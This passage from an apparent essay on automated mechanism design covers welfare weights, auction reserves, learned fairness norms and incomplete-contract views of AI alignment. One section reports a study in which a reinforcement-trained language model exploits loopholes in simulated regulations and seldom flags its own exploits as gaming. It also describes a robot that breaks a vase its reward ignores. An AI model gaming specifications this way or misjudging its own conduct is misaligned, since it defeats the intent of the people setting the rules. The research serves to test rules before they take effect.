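| 50% | 0.85 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.65 | 0.125 | −0.75 |
| 80% | 0.40 | −0.50 | −2.00 |

A positive average weight can also hide a group whose weight is negative. Suppose 40% of people earn more than $60,000, where the rate is 70%, and 20% earn more than $95,000, where the rate is 40%. With *e* at 0.25 and α at 1.5, the average weights above these incomes are 0.125 and 0.75, both positive. But the total weight above $60,000 is 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05, while the total above $95,000 is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The 20% of people between the two incomes account for the difference of −0.10, so their average weight is −0.5. This check is worth doing when tax rates fall as income rises, as they did in some of the AI Economist's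 schedules.

The same reasoning works for auctions. Suppose bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the seller has no use for the object. If the designer gives revenue a weight of 1 and bidders' gains a weight of β, Myerson's virtual values imply that the best reserve price *r* satisfies r/(1 − r) = 1 − β. A reserve of 1/2 implies that bidders' gains have no weight, and a reserve of 1/3 implies that they have half the weight of revenue. A reserve of 0.6 implies a weight of −0.5. Here too the designer has probably made a mistake, since lowering the reserve to 1/2 would help both the seller and the bidders.

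### What governments' weights look like

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) traces this approach, which economists call the inverse-optimum method, to work by Christiansen in 1977. François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro later applied it to France and found that, under some plausible assumptions about how people respond to tax, the French system gave the richest people a negative weight.

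The Netherlands suits this method because its political parties publish detailed tax plans before elections. In *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017) calculated the weights implied by each plan. Every party gave middle incomes more weight than the poor and gave the rich a weight close to zero. These weights also hardly differed from those of the existing tax system. It is hard to believe that every party thinks a middle earner needs money more than a poor person does, and Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the weights reflect political considerations.

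De Boer, Jongen and Koot (2018) calculated welfare weights for Dutch couples before and after a series of reforms. Before the reforms, the weights mostly behaved as expected. Afterwards, they no longer fell steadily with income and were sometimes negative, which suggests that some changes could have benefited everyone. But the government might also have wanted to influence whether families paid for childcare or provided it themselves. The method has no separate term for such aims, so it includes them in the welfare weights.

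*Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (Hendren 2020) weights gains at each income by what it costs the government to give someone at that income an extra dollar, after people adjust how much they work. Hendren does not interpret these weights as moral views. For the United States, he finds that a gain to the poor should count roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as the same gain to the rich, because the government could turn a dollar of gains for the poor into $1.50 to $2 for the rich by making taxes less progressive.

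In *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, Lockwood and Weinzierl are more sceptical. They worked out the weights for American taxes from 1979 to 2010 and concluded that either the method is a poor guide to what society values or some of economists' standard assumptions are wrong.

Saez's formula may not apply to learned tax schedules, as the AI Economist's simulated economy showed. With α at 1.5, a 20% tax rate in that economy would imply an average weight of 0.67 using the elasticity that Zheng and colleagues estimated, but −0.13 using the elasticity that worked best in the formula.

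In *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights*, Isaak and Jessen (2023) simulate a tax cut worth 100 euros for each hundredth of the income distribution, let people change their hours, and record what the cut costs the government. If the tax system is optimal, they can calculate from that cost how much weight the system places on the group. The same procedure should suit a program like the AI Economist, which already has a simulator. A critic could give each group of simulated workers a few more coins, train them again, and measure how much tax revenue the planner loses.

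### What the weights can't show

Weights based on income contain no information about entitlements. Suppose a government takes $1,000 from one person who earns $80,000 and gives it to another who also earns $80,000. The weights stay the same whether the first person owed the second the money or the second is a minister's cousin.

The painting raises the same problem, because equal weights on the two spouses are consistent with both a design that leaves the wife her half and one that takes it. Nozick objected to judging a distribution without its history, and his objection therefore applies to the inverse-optimum method as much as to the objectives it uncovers.

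Saez and Stantcheva (2016) allow welfare weights to depend on more than income, such as whether someone earned their money or was lucky. This helps a designer who is choosing a tax and already knows which facts matter, but not a critic who is trying to infer the designer's weights from a schedule that depends only on income. Such a schedule taxes lucky and hard-working people with equal incomes the same, whatever its designer thinks of them.

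### Learning a norm from examples

Some norms are easier to recognise than to write down. PreferenceNet, which Neehar Peri, Michael Curry and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a second neural network to RegretNet. This second network learns to score allocations from examples labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The auction network then trains to earn revenue, keep regret low and score well with the second network. During training it starts to produce allocations unlike the original examples, so the researchers label some of these too and retrain the second network. They tested the method with formal definitions of fairness and with judgements collected from people.

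Democratic AI also replaced a formula with human judgement, but its voters mostly judged their own payouts, whereas people who label examples can judge how a rule treats others.

The designer still enforces a learned norm through an estimate, so the auction network can improve its score with allocations that the scorer wrongly accepts. RegretNet could do the same with lies that its search missed. The extra labels reduce this problem only for the kinds of allocation that people have looked at.

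The information in each example matters even more. If the examples show who gets each item but not who had it before, an auction that gives Ben his own bicycle looks the same as one that gives him Ada's. The scorer can't learn to distinguish the two, however many examples people label. Somebody has to realise that ownership matters before choosing what to record, and a designer who realises that could write the constraint directly.

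### Changing one fact at a time

A simpler test is to run a mechanism twice on the same case with one fact changed. If a tax program charges a tall person more than a short one with the same income, the tax depends on height. If the painting goes to a different spouse when the program receives their details in the opposite order, the design fails the symmetry test that Jameson and colleagues applied to their rating rule. The test doesn't require reading the program's code, so it works on a neural network as well as on a formula.

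A program can pass the test and still discriminate. A tax that depends on shoe size but not height would not change when only height changed, even though taller people tend to have larger feet. To catch this, the designer also has to compare average results for tall and short people and decide whether any difference has an acceptable explanation.

The same test can show whether a mechanism ignores something that should matter. In the expected-externality mechanism for one seller and one buyer, changing who initially owned the object doesn't change the allocation or the payments. An inspector could discover this omission without understanding the algebra, but would have to think of testing for it.

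### Measures kept out of the search

Designers can also keep some measures out of the search and check them only at the end. In Medi-Sim, the simulated hospital, a withheld record of which patients the teams chose would have exposed the side effect of the billing audits. The hidden tests that Vempaty and colleagues used work the same way.

A measure withheld from the objective becomes a weaker check each time someone uses it to reject a design. Suppose a city rejects an evolved budgeting rule because it neglects a poor district, and reruns the search until a rule passes. The city has selected for a good result on that measure, much as if the measure had been in the objective from the start. The rule that passes may treat the district well in general, or only in the cases the city checked. Testing on new cases helps, and so does having an outside body apply the measure and report only whether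 a design passed.

### Searching draft rules for loopholes

Tests like these depend on somebody suspecting a particular fault, but a language model can search more widely. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations that authorities later amended to close loopholes. The researchers removed the amendments and used reinforcement learning to train a model to score well under the original rules, without asking it to look for loopholes.

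The model wrote its plans in plain English, and a second model simulated the outcome of each plan and scored it. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it and training continued. The trained model rediscovered loopholes corresponding to 61% of the historical amendments. Other search methods with the same number of attempts found between 43% and 54%. For drug patents, the model found loopholes in roughly the order American law had dealt with them, then found some that Congress has discussed but not closed.

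The model may have memorized some of these loopholes, which were public knowledge. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because the model also found about 52% of the loopholes planted in fictional rule systems. But collecting many answers from the same model without further training uncovered 61% of those planted loopholes, so a ministry with a draft rule could reasonably start with that cheaper method.

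Liu and colleagues suggest testing rules like this before they take effect and having human experts check the findings. When they asked the model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative, so a model that designs a mechanism is a poor judge of whether it has gamed the specification. When they extended five of the runs from 10 rounds to 100, the model kept finding loopholes, and many of the later plans followed the wording of the new rules but used the same underlying trick.

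Their search works from the position of someone subject to the rules. A designer could also use it to test the specification, by searching for the highest-scoring mechanism that satisfies every written constraint and showing the result to the people it would affect. Conitzer and Sandholm's program unintentionally produced a design suited to this test when it proposed burning the painting. Reading that design would have shown that the specification allowed this, which a proof of truthfulness could not have shown.

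### Objectives as incomplete contracts

All these checks assume that a designer who finds a gap can fill it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that there will always be more gaps. It compares the objective given to an AI system with a contract between an employer and a worker. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that nobody can write a complete contract. People can't foresee everything, writing down what they do foresee is costly, and a court can't verify every fact that matters. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither party means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop. The paper argues that badly specified rewards are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

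Human contracts work despite their gaps because other institutions fill them. Suppose a company pays someone for each box they carry across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks round it because, if they broke it, a court might make them pay for it, other employers might hear about it, and they would feel ashamed. A robot with the same contract as its reward function knocks the vase over because nothing in that function penalizes the damage.

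Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action. They don't propose giving the robot a list of norms, which they think would be as impossible as a complete contract. Breaking the vase might be acceptable if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, but not if the vase is sacred. Predicting condemnation differs from learning what individuals prefer, because a norm belongs to a group. Most people at an auction might privately like to see Ada's car sell cheaply, and still condemn anyone who sold it without asking her.

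Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when only some parts of a job can be measured, strong rewards for those parts can do harm. Teachers paid by test results teach to the test, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, even an accurate measure may not belong in an automated designer's objective. If a hospital can measure waiting times well but quality of care badly, rewarding short waits less may produce better care.

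Ownership has a special role in this theory. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore argued in the 1980s that, because contracts leave cases open, somebody must have the authority to decide them, and that owning an asset gives a person this authority. On this view, a mechanism that ignores ownership breaks a norm and also removes the person who would have dealt with whatever the designer forgot. For example, Ada might refuse to sell her car this week because she has promised to drive a neighbour to hospital. Her right to refuse lets her keep that promise even though no specification would include it.

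### Aligning institutions as well as programs

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the argument beyond individual AI systems in *Full-Stack Alignment*. A program that does what its operator wants can still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with what other people value. On a social network, for example, a user's wish for connection becomes a measure of engagement, then a count of daily users, then quarterly revenue. They want both AI systems and the institutions around them to respond to people's values, a goal they call full-stack alignment.

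"Full-Stack Alignment" argues that both of the usual ways to represent values are inadequate. A preference ranking records what somebody chose but not why, so it can't distinguish a compulsion from a conviction. Written principles leave interpretation to whichever model applies them. The paper instead proposes "thick models of value", structured descriptions that separate lasting values and shared norms from passing tastes and include the reasons behind them. Economic mechanisms are one of five intended uses, though the paper describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical".

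A standard auction is an extreme case of what Edelman and colleagues object to. It represents everything Ada feels about her car as the number 10, which could mean that she would happily sell for 11 or that she said 10 because someone insisted on a figure. A richer description could record the difference, but it could also give the designer a new way to override her. If a mechanism may dismiss some preferences as fads or addictions, somebody has to decide which ones, and a designer seeking a high score has an obvious reason to dismiss those of an owner whose refusal gets in the way. Edelman and colleagues say that their approach doesn't impose any one vision of the good life, but a mechanism built on it would need strong protection against dismissing preferences for this reason.

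### Whether constraints and testing are enough

A more conventional designer can reply that mechanisms don't need any of this. A household robot may face any situation, but an auction or a tax has a known set of outcomes, and the norms that apply to it are few enough to write down. One constraint can cover many cases. The rule "Nobody ends up worse off than if they had kept what they own" would have protected Ada's car, the wife's half of the painting and the French villagers' fields, without the designer having to anticipate each case.

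Written constraints have other advantages. A program can prove that a mechanism satisfies them, citizens can argue about them in public, and a judge can enforce them. Nobody can yet do these things with a neural network's model of what a community would condemn. People can also add a norm that turns out to be missing, as United did within three weeks of dragging a passenger off its plane.

The reply is convincing when a seller owns everything on offer and bidders are free to leave, but it is weaker elsewhere. The ownership constraint needs a figure that only the owner knows, and requiring consent instead lets a single owner block a useful project. Adding a rule after each failure also has a poor record under strong optimisation, as the repeated patches in Liu and colleagues' simulations showed. Stronger automated designers will make this worse, since they can find gaps that earlier searches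 would have missed.

Supporters of both positions would write down the norms they know and test the result, but they disagree about cases nobody foresaw. The conventional designer wants the mechanism to follow its text, or to stop and leave things as they are until people amend it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want the system to infer the missing term, as a worker does with the vase. The choice depends on whether waiting does more harm than a wrong guess. An advertising platform that runs the same auction millions of times can wait for complaints. A program that reassigns farmland may run only once, and people will have built on the fields by the time complaints arrive.

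The literature on contracts offers a third arrangement, which doesn't require a machine to understand norms. The parties can leave a term open and name someone to settle it later. In a designed mechanism, that could be a right of appeal to a person who can overrule the result. Tshilidzi Marwala proposes something similar for African markets in United Nations University's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* (2026). He would require every large automated market to have a stress test before it opens and a named regulator with the power to withdraw the market. A court that takes a year over one case can't supervise a market that makes thousands of decisions an hour, but it could still hear the first few complaints, provided that the mechanism stops while it does.
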